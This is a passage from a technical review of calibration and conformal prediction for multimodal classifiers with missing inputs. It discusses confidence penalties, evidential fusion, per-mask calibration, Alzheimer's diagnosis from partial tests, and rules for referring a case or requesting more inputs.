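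The perfect classifier also reproduces the pattern that Liu and colleagues found. It always follows A, so it makes 100 errors in the 1,000 cases. B disagrees with A in 80 of those errors and in 180 of the 900 correct predictions, so confidence degradation occurs in 80% of errors and 20% of correct predictions. The drop in confidence is useful here because a person who was sent the 260 cases of disagreement would see 80 of the 100 errors.

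In this example, a classifier can avoid the penalty completely by giving 90% confidence when the sensors disagree, although it would be right in only 69% of those cases. It could also give 69% whenever it has only one sensor, which is too low for both A and B. Or it could ignore B whenever A is present. Every confidence would then be calibrated, but the Brier score would rise from 0.075 to 0.090 because the classifier would no longer separate the safer cases from the riskier ones.

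In practice, training balances the penalty against the ordinary loss. Liu and colleagues give their penalty a weight of 2. If the combined classifier and the two separate ones each have an ordinary log loss of equal weight, and the artificial failures are left out, the total loss is lowest when the combined confidence in cases of disagreement is 83% and confidence from A alone falls from 90% to 87%. The penalty would therefore make a calibrated classifier overconfident in cases of disagreement, which are the ones that need checking.

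Penalizing the loss has a similar problem. When A and B disagree, adding B raises the log loss from 0.11 to 0.37 if A is right and lowers it from 2.30 to 1.18 if A is wrong. The average over all 260 such cases falls from 0.78 to 0.62, so B is worth having even though it increases the loss in most of them. A counterintuitive rate of zero isn't a sensible target either.

### What remains of the case for the penalty

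Real networks don't start out calibrated, so a penalty that would harm a perfect classifier may still help an overconfident one, as measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest. On HMDB51, their penalty reduced the average combined confidence of wrong predictions from 0.80 to 0.63, while that of correct predictions rose from 0.95 to 0.96. The confidence of wrong predictions also fell on the other three datasets.

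Liu and colleagues explain this with an example in which a clip's sound is corrupted and the audio classifier is confidently wrong, while the images indicate the right answer. Raising the combined confidence reduces the penalty but increases the ordinary loss if the combined prediction is wrong. Training can avoid this conflict by making the audio classifier less confident. On HMDB51, the average confidence of wrong predictions from video images alone did fall, from 0.77 to 0.46.

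These averages allow only a rough check of calibration. The classifier's accuracy on HMDB51 was about 86% without the penalty and 87% with it. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about seven percentage points without the penalty and five with it, so the penalty reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

There is also some evidence that the confidence penalty makes classifiers more robust. With strong noise on one input of the bird dataset, accuracy was 81.1% with the penalty that Ma and colleagues used and 71.2% without it, although both figures varied by several points between runs. A developer could reasonably use the penalty to improve robustness and choose its weight by checking ECE for each mask.

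A weaker form of the principle holds for a perfect classifier. Among all cases with the same reading from A, adding B can't lower average confidence. In the table above it stays at 90%, since 0.74 × 97.3% + 0.26 × 69.2% = 90%. If a network's average confidence rises when an input is removed, something is wrong with the network. Comparing average confidence with accuracy for each mask would reveal the fault without counting disagreement between sensors as a problem.

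### Counting the evidence from each input

The preprint *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) distinguishes how much evidence the classifier has from how strongly that evidence favours one class. It combines a network designed for missing inputs with separate calibration for each pattern of missing inputs.

The network is trained with modality dropout, which removes whole inputs at random. A clip with text, sound and images may appear once with all three and later with only the sound, so the network learns to predict from incomplete cases. In the experiments on real data, each input had a 20% or 30% chance of being removed.

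Each modality then has its own output, which assigns a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ to each of the $K$ classes. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / \Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$. The "vacuity", $K/\Sigma$, equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

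Suppose sensor A gives 8 units of evidence for yes and none for no. Its parameters are 9 and 1, so the probability of yes is 90% and the vacuity is 2/10, or 0.2. Sensor B gives 3 units for no and none for yes. Its parameters are 1 and 4, so the probability of no is 80% and the vacuity is 2/5, or 0.4.

A version of Dempster's rule, from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, combines them:

$$e_k = e_k^A + e_k^B + \frac{e_k^A\, e_k^B}{K}.$$

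The result is 8 units of evidence for yes and 3 for no, so the parameters are 9 and 4. The probability of yes is 9/13, or 69%, the correct answer from earlier. If both sensors' evidence is for yes, the rule gives 8 + 3 + 12 = 23 units and a probability of 96%, close to the correct 97%. A missing sensor contributes zero evidence, so the other sensor's output doesn't change.

When the sensors disagree, vacuity falls to 2/13, or about 0.15, even though confidence also falls. Adding an input can't increase vacuity under this rule, because evidence only accumulates. Vacuity therefore meets the kind of constraint that the 2023 penalty was meant to impose on confidence, and confidence can still fall when inputs conflict.

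The example works well because the sensors are independent and each one's evidence matches its reliability. A trained network isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. Moayedikia's network also adds an output based on all the available inputs together, so the combination can count the same evidence twice. Low vacuity doesn't imply a reliable prediction. On UR-FUNNY, a two-class task of deciding whether part of a talk is humorous, vacuity averaged only 0.065 with all inputs present, but accuracy was 60.7%.

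### Coverage for each mask

The last step turns the probabilities into prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. Each class gets a score

$$1 - \pi_k + \lambda u,$$

where $\pi_k$ is its predicted probability, $u$ is the vacuity and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen on validation data. The set contains every class whose score is no higher than a threshold, and each mask has its own threshold. This is stratified calibration with the masks as strata, so the guarantee from the previous section applies to each one.

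The vacuity term adds the same amount to every class's score in a case, so if $\lambda$ is positive, a case with higher vacuity, and so less evidence, oddly gets a smaller prediction set than another case with the same probabilities and mask. Coverage for each mask is still valid because the threshold accounts for the term.

The results for CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of video clips with seven levels of sentiment, are averages over five training runs.

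| Inputs present | Coverage | Accuracy | Average vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, audio, visual | 88.6% | 45.3% | 0.173 |
| Text, audio | 89.6% | 43.6% | 0.202 |
| Text, visual | 88.6% | 45.5% | 0.211 |
| Audio, visual | 90.2% | 40.7% | 0.278 |
| Text | 90.2% | 45.3% | 0.242 |
| Audio | 88.1% | 39.2% | 0.312 |
| Visual | 90.7% | 41.7% | 0.328 |

Coverage is within two percentage points of the target for every mask. We could not expect it to be much closer, because 1,995 calibration cases spread evenly over seven masks give 285 each, and coverage then has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between calibration sets. Coverage ranged from 88.9% to 89.3% on AVMNIST, which pairs images of digits with recordings of spoken digits, and from 87.7% to 92.2% on UR-FUNNY. In a simulation with 15 masks and only 1,500 calibration cases, it ranged from 85.6% to 94.7%.

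Vacuity reflects which inputs matter as well as how many there are. On CMU-MOSEI, it is lower with text alone than with audio and visual inputs together. However, vacuity is 40% higher with text alone than with all three inputs, even though accuracy is the same.

Moayedikia gives set sizes only as averages over masks, so we can't tell how much each missing input enlarges the sets. On average, the sets contain 5.65 of the 10 digits on AVMNIST, 4.72 of the 7 sentiment levels on CMU-MOSEI and 1.72 of the 2 answers on UR-FUNNY. At least 72% of the UR-FUNNY sets must therefore contain both answers, which makes them uninformative.

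The preprint compares these results with a single threshold for all masks.

| Dataset | Single threshold, complete inputs | Single threshold, incomplete inputs | Threshold per mask, incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | 89.3% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| CMU-MOSEI | 87.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| UR-FUNNY | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.1% |

The comparison probably makes separate thresholds look better than they are. If the single threshold had been set on calibration cases with the same mix of masks as the test cases, its overall coverage would be near 90%. It was 74.2%, 93.4% and 94.4% on the three datasets, while coverage on complete inputs was always close to 90%, so the threshold seems to have been set on complete cases only. A pooled threshold, like the one Azizi tested, would have been a stronger baseline.

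Losing an input doesn't always make a classifier overconfident. On AVMNIST, the single threshold gave sets that were too small when an input was missing. On CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY, it gave sets that were larger than necessary, so the probabilities were too cautious. A penalty on confidence with fewer inputs could only make them more cautious, whereas separate thresholds correct both overconfidence and excessive caution.

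### The source of the guarantee and its cost

The preprint's abstract credits the coverage guarantee to "architectural integration rather than post-hoc recalibration". The method section contradicts this by attributing the guarantee only to the calibration by mask, which happens after training. The design also includes an optional training term meant to make the prediction sets smaller, but Moayedikia switched it off in all experiments on real data.

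Calibration by mask would give the same guarantee for an ordinary classifier, even one trained without modality dropout or evidence outputs. In Azizi's experiments in the previous section, it restored coverage for models trained only on complete data. A better architecture could still make the sets smaller, because with more accurate and better-ranked probabilities, fewer wrong classes score below the threshold. The preprint doesn't test this, which would require applying calibration by mask to an ordinary classifier with the same underlying network and comparing the set sizes.

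The architecture shows no clear advantage in the other comparisons. With complete inputs, its accuracy on AVMNIST was 71.3%, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary classifier with temperature scaling. The two scored 45.3% and 45.4% on CMU-MOSEI, and 60.7% and 58.8% on UR-FUNNY, where results varied by several points between runs. The sets on UR-FUNNY were smaller than those from the single threshold (1.72 answers instead of 1.83), but the single threshold also had higher coverage than required.

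The main drawback of calibration by mask is that it needs a lot of labelled data. With $M$ modalities there are $2^M - 1$ masks, and Moayedikia recommends about 100 calibration cases for each. If every mask is equally common, three modalities need about 700 cases, five need about 3,100 and ten need about 102,300. If a mask occurs in one case in a thousand, it takes about 100,000 ordinary cases to collect 100 examples of it.

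For five or more modalities, Moayedikia suggests grouping masks that differ in only a few inputs and calibrating each group together. The guarantee then applies to the group as a whole, and the preprint doesn't test how well this works. On UR-FUNNY, "text and audio" differs from "audio" by a single input, but average vacuity is 0.082 with text and 0.196 without it, because the text carries most of the information. A shared threshold could give too much coverage to one mask and too little to the other. It would make more sense to group masks with similar errors, using data separate from the calibration set.

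Hiding inputs in complete cases, as Azizi does, avoids most of the labelling if inputs go missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Moayedikia also hides inputs but uses each case with only one mask, so CMU-MOSEI provides about 285 calibration cases per mask instead of 1,995. Using every case with every mask would require 1,023,000 predictions for ten modalities and 1,000 complete cases, but no additional labelling.

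## Alzheimer's diagnosis from combinations of tests not found in the training cohort

Some combinations of inputs never occur in the data available for calibration. This is a practical problem in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, because few patients have every test. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (Nguyen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to diagnose from any combination of three modalities and measures its calibration for each combination, including three combinations that never occur in the training cohort. The work is a preprint, but its level of detail is unusual. According to the review *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), studies of whether such models transfer to new settings mostly leave calibration out.

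### Seven combinations, three of them never observed

The training data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research cohort with 16,247 visits by 3,685 participants. The model classifies the patient at each visit as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. It uses three modalities:

- Clinical data: age, medical history, vital signs, a neurological examination and medication.
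- Biospecimen data: the APOE genotype, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's, and levels of amyloid and tau proteins in cerebrospinal fluid (CSF), which requires a lumbar puncture.
- Imaging data: the volume, surface area and thickness of brain regions, measured from an MRI scan.

Nguyen and colleagues left out cognitive test scores, because doctors had used them to make the diagnoses.

Clinical, biospecimen and imaging data are all present at 70.1% of visits, and 2.2% have clinical and imaging data only. The other 27.7% have clinical data, with or without biospecimen data. Since every visit has clinical data, three of the seven possible combinations never occur: biospecimen data alone, imaging alone, and those two together. The only way to test them is to hide data the patient did have. Testing biospecimen data with imaging, for example, means withholding the clinical record from a complete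 visit.

CSF is an important test, but its results exist for only 24.3% of visits, so at least 65% of the visits counted as complete lack them. A visit can count as complete without CSF results because a genotype alone qualifies as biospecimen data. A person's genotype doesn't change, so one measurement counts for all their visits. When CSF results are missing, the model receives the average CSF values and a flag. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making CSF a separate modality, which would raise the number of combinations to 15.

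### How the model fills in missing tests

Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teachers are "privileged", meaning they use information a doctor wouldn't have for a new patient. The training is "on-policy" because one teacher assesses values that the student has filled in. Nguyen and colleagues call the method GRIP.

1. A separate network for each modality compresses the data into a summary of 128 numbers.
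2. An imputation teacher learns to predict a missing summary from the other summaries and the true diagnosis. A diagnosis teacher learns to diagnose from all the modalities the patient had.
3. The student trains on copies of each visit with different modalities hidden, so that it sees every possible combination. It fills each gap with a random draw from a predicted distribution. If two modalities are missing, the second draw takes the first into account.
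4. Training moves the student's distribution for each gap towards the imputation teacher's.
5. The student's classifier learns from the true diagnosis and from the diagnosis teacher's probabilities. A penalty also encourages it to give similar answers for two different draws.

For a new patient, the student works without the teachers and draws each missing summary once.

The random draws are meant to make the model's confidence reflect the uncertainty caused by the missing tests. Replacing them with the mean of the predicted distribution raised the average ECE across the seven combinations from 3.4% to 6.6%. Training without either teacher, which amounts to ordinary modality dropout, gave an average of 5.3%.

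However, the draws may not represent the full uncertainty. In step 4, the student minimizes

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q_S(z \mid c)\ \|\ q_T(z \mid c, y)\bigr),$$

where KL is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, $z$ is the missing summary, $c$ is the information from the other modalities and $y$ is the diagnosis, which only the teacher receives. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be normal or to have Alzheimer's, and the teacher predicts a brain measurement of 0 in one case and 4 in the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. The student's best single bell curve under this loss has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The real spread across both diagnoses is 2.2, and a value of 2 is not typical of either. The second draw in step 5 uses twice the standard deviation, which may partly compensate. The draws may also help simply because random noise makes a network less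 likely to overfit.

### Calibration by combination

Nguyen and colleagues set aside 737 participants for testing and divided the rest into five folds. They trained each method on four folds and validated it on the fifth, using each fold for validation in turn and three random seeds each time, which gave 15 runs per method. No participant was in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. To test each combination of modalities, they used every test visit that had all of them and hid any other modalities. They also tested each visit with all the modalities it originally had.

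The table gives averages over the 15 runs, before any temperature scaling. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with a given diagnosis above those without it, and 50% is chance. The last column gives the range for the nine methods compared with GRIP.

| Inputs | Occurs in ADNI | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | ECE, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | yes | 51.5% | 67.5% | 3.9% | 4.0–15.1% |
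| Biospecimen | no | 44.4% | 61.7% | 2.7% | 2.2–12.4% |
| Imaging | no | 57.5% | 76.2% | 3.9% | 7.6–25.3% |
| Clinical, biospecimen | yes | 53.7% | 71.6% | 2.7% | 4.0–16.6% |
| Clinical, imaging | yes | 61.0% | 78.9% | 3.8% | 6.6–21.8% |
| Biospecimen, imaging | no | 58.4% | 77.3% | 3.4% | 6.3–24.2% |
| All three | yes | 61.3% | 79.8% | 3.2% | 6.1–21.9% |
| As really acquired | | 59.6% | 78.0% | 2.8% | 5.6–17.2% |

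GRIP is no worse calibrated on the three combinations that never occur in ADNI than on the other four. But it had trained on all seven, because step 3 hides inputs in every possible way. The experiment therefore doesn't test calibration on combinations that are new to the model.

Even with good calibration, these predictions aren't very informative. With biospecimen data alone, GRIP is right 44.4% of the time, while always answering "mildly impaired" would be right at about 41% of ADNI visits.

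GRIP's calibration advantage is larger when no modality is missing than when only clinical data is available. With all three modalities, GRIP's ECE is 3.2% and the best competitor's is 6.1%. With clinical data alone, the best competitor's ECE is 4.0%, almost the same as GRIP's. Most of the other methods are worst calibrated when imaging is present. This fits the idea that GRIP's training reduces overfitting in general, in addition to any benefit from handling missing tests.

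### One temperature per combination

Nguyen and colleagues then recalibrated every method, including GRIP, by temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each combination of tests. A single temperature would have suited some methods poorly because their calibration error varied between combinations. For example, MoE-Retriever, which borrows missing information from other patients, had an ECE of 25.3% with imaging alone and 4.4% with biospecimen data alone. Using separate temperatures is similar to calibration by mask, but simpler and without its coverage guarantee.

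They don't report ECE for each combination after this step, so a full before-and-after comparison isn't possible. Instead, they plot accuracy against confidence for all test visits, with the modalities each visit really had. On ADNI, the temperatures brought every method close to perfect calibration in this plot, and GRIP without a temperature already matched the recalibrated neural networks. But the plot pools the combinations and contains no cases from the three that never occur. The temperatures for those three could only be fitted and checked on visits with hidden data.

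### The same temperatures in other cohorts

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the methods on two other cohorts, the Australian cohort AIBL (1,674 visits) and OASIS-3 (8,407 visits). Neither shares CSF data with ADNI, so they retrained each method on ADNI using only the inputs that ADNI and the test cohort had in common. They kept the temperatures fitted on ADNI.

| Method | ECE, AIBL | ECE, OASIS-3 |
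|---|---|---|
| GRIP | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| XGBoost | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Eight other neural networks | 8.2–14.1% | 8.6–19.8% |

XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method that accepts missing values, was about as well calibrated as GRIP on both cohorts when given one temperature per combination of tests. It did this without any teachers or filled-in tests. The table of external results gives ECE only after recalibration, so it doesn't show how much the ADNI temperatures helped, or whether they made some methods worse.

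We can expect problems partly because the cohorts have different mixes of diagnoses. About 41% of ADNI visits are by cognitively normal people, compared with 77% in OASIS-3. Suppose a model calibrated on ADNI gives a patient a 40% chance of being normal, 45% of mild impairment and 15% of Alzheimer's. If people with the same diagnosis have similar test results in both cohorts, we can correct these probabilities for OASIS-3 by multiplying each one by that diagnosis's frequency in OASIS-3, dividing by its frequency in ADNI, and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. This gives about 78%, 8% and 14%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it never changes which diagnosis is most likely. Reweighting by frequency wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because the cohorts also define mild impairment differently.

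### Adjusting confidence by the importance of the missing test

A temperature for each combination is based on the model's errors with that combination. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, instead adjust uncertainty by how important the missing modality usually is. Their network ignores missing inputs rather than filling them in. They measure the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy $H$, which for two diagnoses runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (50% each), and increase it to

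$$H_{\text{adj}} = H \Bigl(1 + \beta \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} I_k\Bigr).$$

$I_k$ is modality $k$'s share of the total importance. To estimate it, they shuffle each feature's values between patients, measure how much the model's loss changes, and average this change over the features in the modality and over all patients. They set $\beta$ to 0.4.

We can't tell from an average like this how confident to be about a particular patient. Suppose two patients without CSF results each have an 80% chance of Alzheimer's. The CSF test would hardly change this figure for the first patient, but for the second it has an 80% chance of raising the figure to 95% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 20%. The average of those outcomes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, so 80% is the right confidence for both patients until they take the test. The importance of the missing test measures only how much the second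 patient would gain from taking it.

The formula also makes the same proportional adjustment for both patients. The average entropy in the experiment rose by 4%, and about 70% of the ADNI scans lacked CSF data, so the increase for a patient without CSF was probably about 6%, which is equivalent to lowering a confidence of 80% to about 78%. The adjusted figure is slightly too low if 80% was already calibrated, but still far too high if only 65% of such patients have Alzheimer's. Finding out which is true requires checking errors among patients without CSF results. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the model's probabilities may already reflect some of the missing information.

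They tested how well the adjustment identified predictions to withhold, using 882 ADNI scans of people who were either normal or had Alzheimer's. The model classified 86.2% of all the scans correctly.

| Rule for withholding predictions | Predictions kept | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy above 0.9 | 774 | 89.3% |
| Adjusted entropy above 0.9 | 756 | 90.0% |

The adjustment withheld 18 more predictions, of which about 11 were right and 7 were wrong. A slightly stricter cut-off on the unadjusted entropy might have done just as well, but Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues didn't compare the two at the same number of predictions kept. They also chose $\beta$ on the same 882 scans. They report ECE for the model's original probabilities but not for the adjusted confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the adjustment improves calibration. They consider the gain modest and note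 that CSF was the only modality often missing in ADNI. In OASIS-3, where every patient lacks CSF data, the same adjustment would apply to everyone and could not change which predictions rank as least certain.

### Hidden tests and tests that were never done

Hiding a test's results from a model is a fair check of its calibration only if patients who had the test resemble those who didn't. Suppose that, among scanned patients with a certain clinical record, 30% have Alzheimer's. With their scans hidden, a model can learn to give these patients a 30% probability and appear well calibrated. If other patients with the same record weren't scanned because they were too confused to lie still, perhaps 60% of them have the disease. The model would still give them 30%, and evaluating it on the scanned patients would not reveal the error.

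*CoPoE* (An and Jang, 2026) notes that tests are often missing for systematic reasons, such as cost, invasiveness or a doctor's judgement that the test was unnecessary. Its experiment hides data from 200 ADNI participants in 15 combinations. Using the same participants each time isolates the effect of the inputs, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish how the model would perform when tests are naturally missing. It reports ECE only for complete inputs.

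Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptAD*, make a similar criticism of removing inputs at random. In their ADNI sample, 176 of 597 participants had no usable set of brain measurements from within 180 days of their scan. The software that produces these measurements can fail or give results that don't pass quality control. The team therefore tested their model both with this natural pattern of missing data and with the measurements deliberately removed. On OASIS-3, removing them changed the AUC by less than 0.003. However, the model still had the scan from which the measurements are derived, and AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on calibration.

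The results that Nguyen and colleagues report allow a rough check for differences between hidden and missing scans. GRIP's accuracy was 59.6% with the modalities each patient really had, and 61.3% on complete visits. If the test set has the same mix of combinations as the whole cohort, accuracy $a$ on the visits without imaging must satisfy

$$0.701 \times 61.3 + 0.022 \times 61.0 + 0.277 \times a = 59.6,$$

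which gives about 55%. The simulated figures for patients without imaging were lower, at 53.7% with biospecimen data and 51.5% without. The same calculation gives a gap in the same direction for all nine other methods. So patients who really had no scan seem to have been somewhat easier to diagnose than those whose scan was hidden, perhaps because the mix of diagnoses was different. All ten methods share one test set, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

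This calculation doesn't work for ECE, because gaps in different groups can cancel out. GRIP's ECE of 2.8% with real missingness is reassuring overall, but about 70% of those visits were complete. Reporting ECE separately for the visits without imaging would show whether calibration also holds for patients who never had a scan. Checking the three combinations that never occur in ADNI would require patients from outside that cohort.

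## Systems that request a missing input or refer the case to a person

A system that lacks a test result can request it or refer the case to a person (a hand-over) instead of making a prediction. In selective prediction, the system answers only the cases with low uncertainty and refers the rest. This can make a mediocre model safe to use, but only if most of its errors are among the uncertain cases.

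*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tests selective prediction in intensive care. The models predict which of 25 conditions a patient has, using health records and chest X-rays from the public MIMIC datasets. Every patient had both inputs, so the experiment tests referral rather than missing data. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability of a condition is 50%.

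The table gives averages over the 25 conditions and five random seeds. "Selective AUC" is the AUC among the patients not referred, averaged as the system refers more of the uncertain ones.

| Model | AUC, all patients | Selective AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 68.1% | 62.5% | 1.4% |
| X-rays only | 65.4% | 64.3% | 9.4% |
| Both | 73.9% | 70.5% | 2.1% |
| Both, with extra weight on rare conditions | 74.2% | 76.4% | 4.9% |

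Combining the inputs improved the AUC, but referring uncertain patients then lowered it. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, the AUC fell from 85.6% to 56.0%, although the ECE was only 0.9%. Referral reduced the AUC by 5.6 points with records alone and by 3.4 points with both inputs, and the combined model had a higher selective AUC than either single-input model. These results don't support the paper's claim that "multimodal fusion substantially degrades selective prediction".

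### Errors on rare conditions

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration that averaging over all patients hides. The combined model's ECE was 2.1% overall, but it averaged 49.2% for patients who had a condition and 8.9% for patients who didn't. Conditions with a higher ECE among patients who had them also tended to have a lower selective AUC, across three ways of combining the inputs. The researchers suggest that the rarity of some conditions is a major factor, but they don't claim to have proved the cause.

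However, even a calibrated classifier can have a large ECE among patients with a rare condition. In the training data, 6.3% of patients had a condition grouped under "other upper respiratory disease". A classifier that gave every patient a 6.3% probability would be calibrated, but its ECE would be 93.7% among patients with the condition and 6.3% among the others. The combined model's ECEs were 92.1% and 5.5%. Its main fault was that it hardly recognized patients with the condition, giving them an average probability of only about 8%. This is still dangerous, because the system treats 8% as a confident "no" and doesn't refer the patient.

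A fall in selective AUC doesn't prove miscalibration either. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 100 patients a 50% probability of a condition and 900 patients a 4% probability. The AUC is 76%. If the system refers the 100 uncertain patients, a doctor sees 50 of the 86 people with the condition, and the classifier's accuracy rises from 91.4% on all patients to 96% on the remaining 900. But those 900 all have the same predicted probability, so the AUC falls to 50%. It would be more useful to report, for each condition, how many affected patients the system refers and how many it wrongly clears.

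Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the selective AUC and made the overall ECE worse. One possible reason is that the weighting raises the predicted probabilities, so the patients most likely to have a condition are no longer the ones closest to 50%. The gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. Temperature scaling left the selective AUC at 70.5%. For a yes-or-no question, dividing the logit by a constant doesn't change how the cases rank by certainty, so the system refers the same patients first.

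### Requests change the group that a case belongs to

A system that requests missing inputs also changes which cases fall under each mask. Suppose it has health records for 1,000 patients and can order a scan for any of them. With a scan, it correctly diagnoses 98% of the 700 easy cases and 75% of the 300 hard ones. A developer who scans everyone will measure 91% accuracy. But if the system orders scans only for the hard cases, its accuracy on scanned patients will be 75%.

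The solution is to run the calibration cases through the same procedure for requesting inputs, then calibrate separately for each mask, using the cases that end with that mask. In the single-author preprint *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, Baghi (2026) proves that the guarantee of stratified calibration still holds if the requests don't depend on the calibration results.

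A system can easily violate this condition, for example by requesting inputs until the model's confidence passes a calibrated cutoff. The cutoff then affects both which cases belong to a mask and how the system treats them. In an extreme example from Baghi, calibration sets a cutoff on an error score so that 90% of cases score below it, and the system assigns a case to a certain mask only if its score is above the cutoff. If the prediction set for that mask uses the same cutoff, it always leaves out the right answer, so its coverage is zero.

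The effect was much smaller on CMU-MOSEI, the sentiment dataset from the section on classifiers. With a target of 90%, coverage was 88.8% when the stopping rule used the calibrated cutoff and 90.1% when it didn't. In a simulation where half of the cases produced confident errors when inputs were missing, coverage fell to 45% when the rule used the cutoff and stayed at 90% when it didn't.

Baghi's method, RouteCert, decides what to request without looking at the calibration results:

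1. One model generates several plausible versions of the missing inputs.
2. A reference model, trained on complete inputs, predicts a label for each version. If all the labels agree, the system stops requesting inputs.
3. Otherwise, it requests the input that it expects to eliminate the most labels per unit of cost. If no single input would help, it considers pairs.
4. It repeats these steps until one label remains, the budget runs out or no affordable request would help.
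5. It then answers if its confidence passes the cutoff for the final mask, and declines if not.

To set the cutoffs, the developer splits each mask's calibration cases in half, chooses a cutoff on one half and tests it on the other. The system uses the cutoff only if the test shows, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of its answers are wrong. Passing the test requires at least 22 answers, even if all are correct, because a system with a 10% error rate would give 22 correct answers in a row with probability $0.9^{22}$, or 9.8%. If a mask fails the test, the system declines all cases with that mask.

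On CMU-MOSEI without any requests, this method answered 99% of complete cases, about 35% of those without audio or video, and none of those without text. Its error rate for the worst mask was 3.4%. A single cutoff for all masks answered a similar share of cases overall, but its error rate for the worst mask was 14.5%.

### Stopping rules and the 10% cap

Baghi also compared RouteCert with rules that use calibration results to decide when to stop, using CMU-MOSEI, IEMOCAP (recorded conversations labelled with four emotions) and MHEALTH (readings from body-worn sensors during 12 activities). The system could recover every missing input. Baghi randomly split the held-out cases into calibration and evaluation halves 50 times and counted how often the error rate for at least one mask exceeded 10%. The table gives the share of cases answered and, in brackets, the share of splits that exceeded the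 10% cap.

| Stopping rule | CMU-MOSEI | IEMOCAP | MHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteCert, requests ignore calibration | 96.9% (8%) | 89.7% (4%) | 91.1% (0%) |
| Calibrated cutoff, separate tests | 41.0% (12%) | 53.4% (12%) | 86.1% (2%) |
| One cutoff for all masks, joint test | 36.3% (0%) | 36.5% (0%) | 61.9% (0%) |
| Cutoff for each mask, joint test | 91.4% (0%) | 77.0% (0%) | 3.3% (0%) |
| Cutoff for each mask, joint test in a fixed order | 93.8% (0%) | 77.7% (0%) | 36.3% (0%) |

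Another rule accepted any cutoff with an observed error rate of at most 10% on the calibration data, without allowing for chance variation. Its error rate exceeded the cap in all 50 splits on all three datasets.

For a joint test, the developer lists complete policies, each specifying what to request, when to stop and when to answer, before looking at the calibration data used for testing. The test covers every policy at every mask and is strict enough that, with 90% probability, all the combinations that pass meet the cap. The developer can then choose whichever policy answers the most cases. If the chosen policy fails at a mask, the system has to decline those cases. Requesting another input instead would send them to later masks, where the test didn't include them.

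Joint tests need more data. Twenty policies and eight masks make 160 combinations, which may raise the number of error-free answers needed per mask from 22 to 71. Testing the policies in an order chosen beforehand, and stopping at the first failure, lowers that number to 42. MHEALTH had only about 25 cases per mask for this step, which explains why the system declined most of its cases.

RouteCert answered the most cases on every dataset, so letting requests depend on the calibration results had no benefit here. It exceeded the cap in a few splits, but it tests each mask separately and allows each test a 10% chance of failure, whereas the joint tests meet a stricter standard. For each dataset, all 50 splits share one trained model and one pool of cases, so the figures in brackets are only a rough guide to the risk.

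### What counts as an error

In these experiments, an error means disagreement with the reference model's prediction from complete inputs, but that prediction is correct in only about 50% of cases on CMU-MOSEI and 60% on IEMOCAP. In an experiment with at most two requests per case, RouteCert kept disagreement below 10% for every mask, but 45.8% of its answers on CMU-MOSEI and 37.8% on IEMOCAP were wrong. When Baghi calibrated against the true labels instead, the system declined every case on both datasets. On a version of MHEALTH with five sensors, where the reference model is about 97% accurate, the system answered 46.7% of cases, and 1.0% of those answers were wrong.

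Another experiment used a cardiologist's diagnosis as the target. The system looked for heart attacks in electrocardiograms from the PTB-XL dataset. It started with one lead (one of the electrical signals in the recording) and could request a second, then the full set of eight independent leads. The requests were simulated, since the recordings already contained every lead. The system answered for 71.2% of 1,904 patients, at about half the cost of requesting every lead, on a scale Baghi chose. Of its answers, 7.4% were wrong, and the error rate was below 10% at all three stages.

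| Cardiologist's diagnosis | Answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 53.5% | 65.8% |
| No heart attack | 76.7% | 98.5% |

These rates imply that about 80 of the system's 100 errors were missed heart attacks. The guarantee allows this because it covers each mask, not each diagnosis. A guarantee for both would need enough calibration cases for every combination of mask and diagnosis.

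### Inputs that go missing because of the outcome

RouteCert needs calibration cases with complete inputs because it has to replay each request. The developer hides some of these inputs at random, but in practice the outcome may affect which inputs are missing, as with the patients in the previous section who were too confused to lie still for a scan.

Suppose half of all patients have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, and prediction sets without the scan contain the right answer for 95% of mild cases and 85% of severe ones. If the developer hides scans at random, coverage is 90%. But if scans are really missing three times as often in severe cases, then 75% of the patients without a scan are severe cases, and coverage is

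$$0.25 \times 95\% + 0.75 \times 85\% = 87.5\%.$$

The size of the drop depends on how much coverage differs between outcomes. If coverage were 90% for both forms of the disease, there would be no drop.

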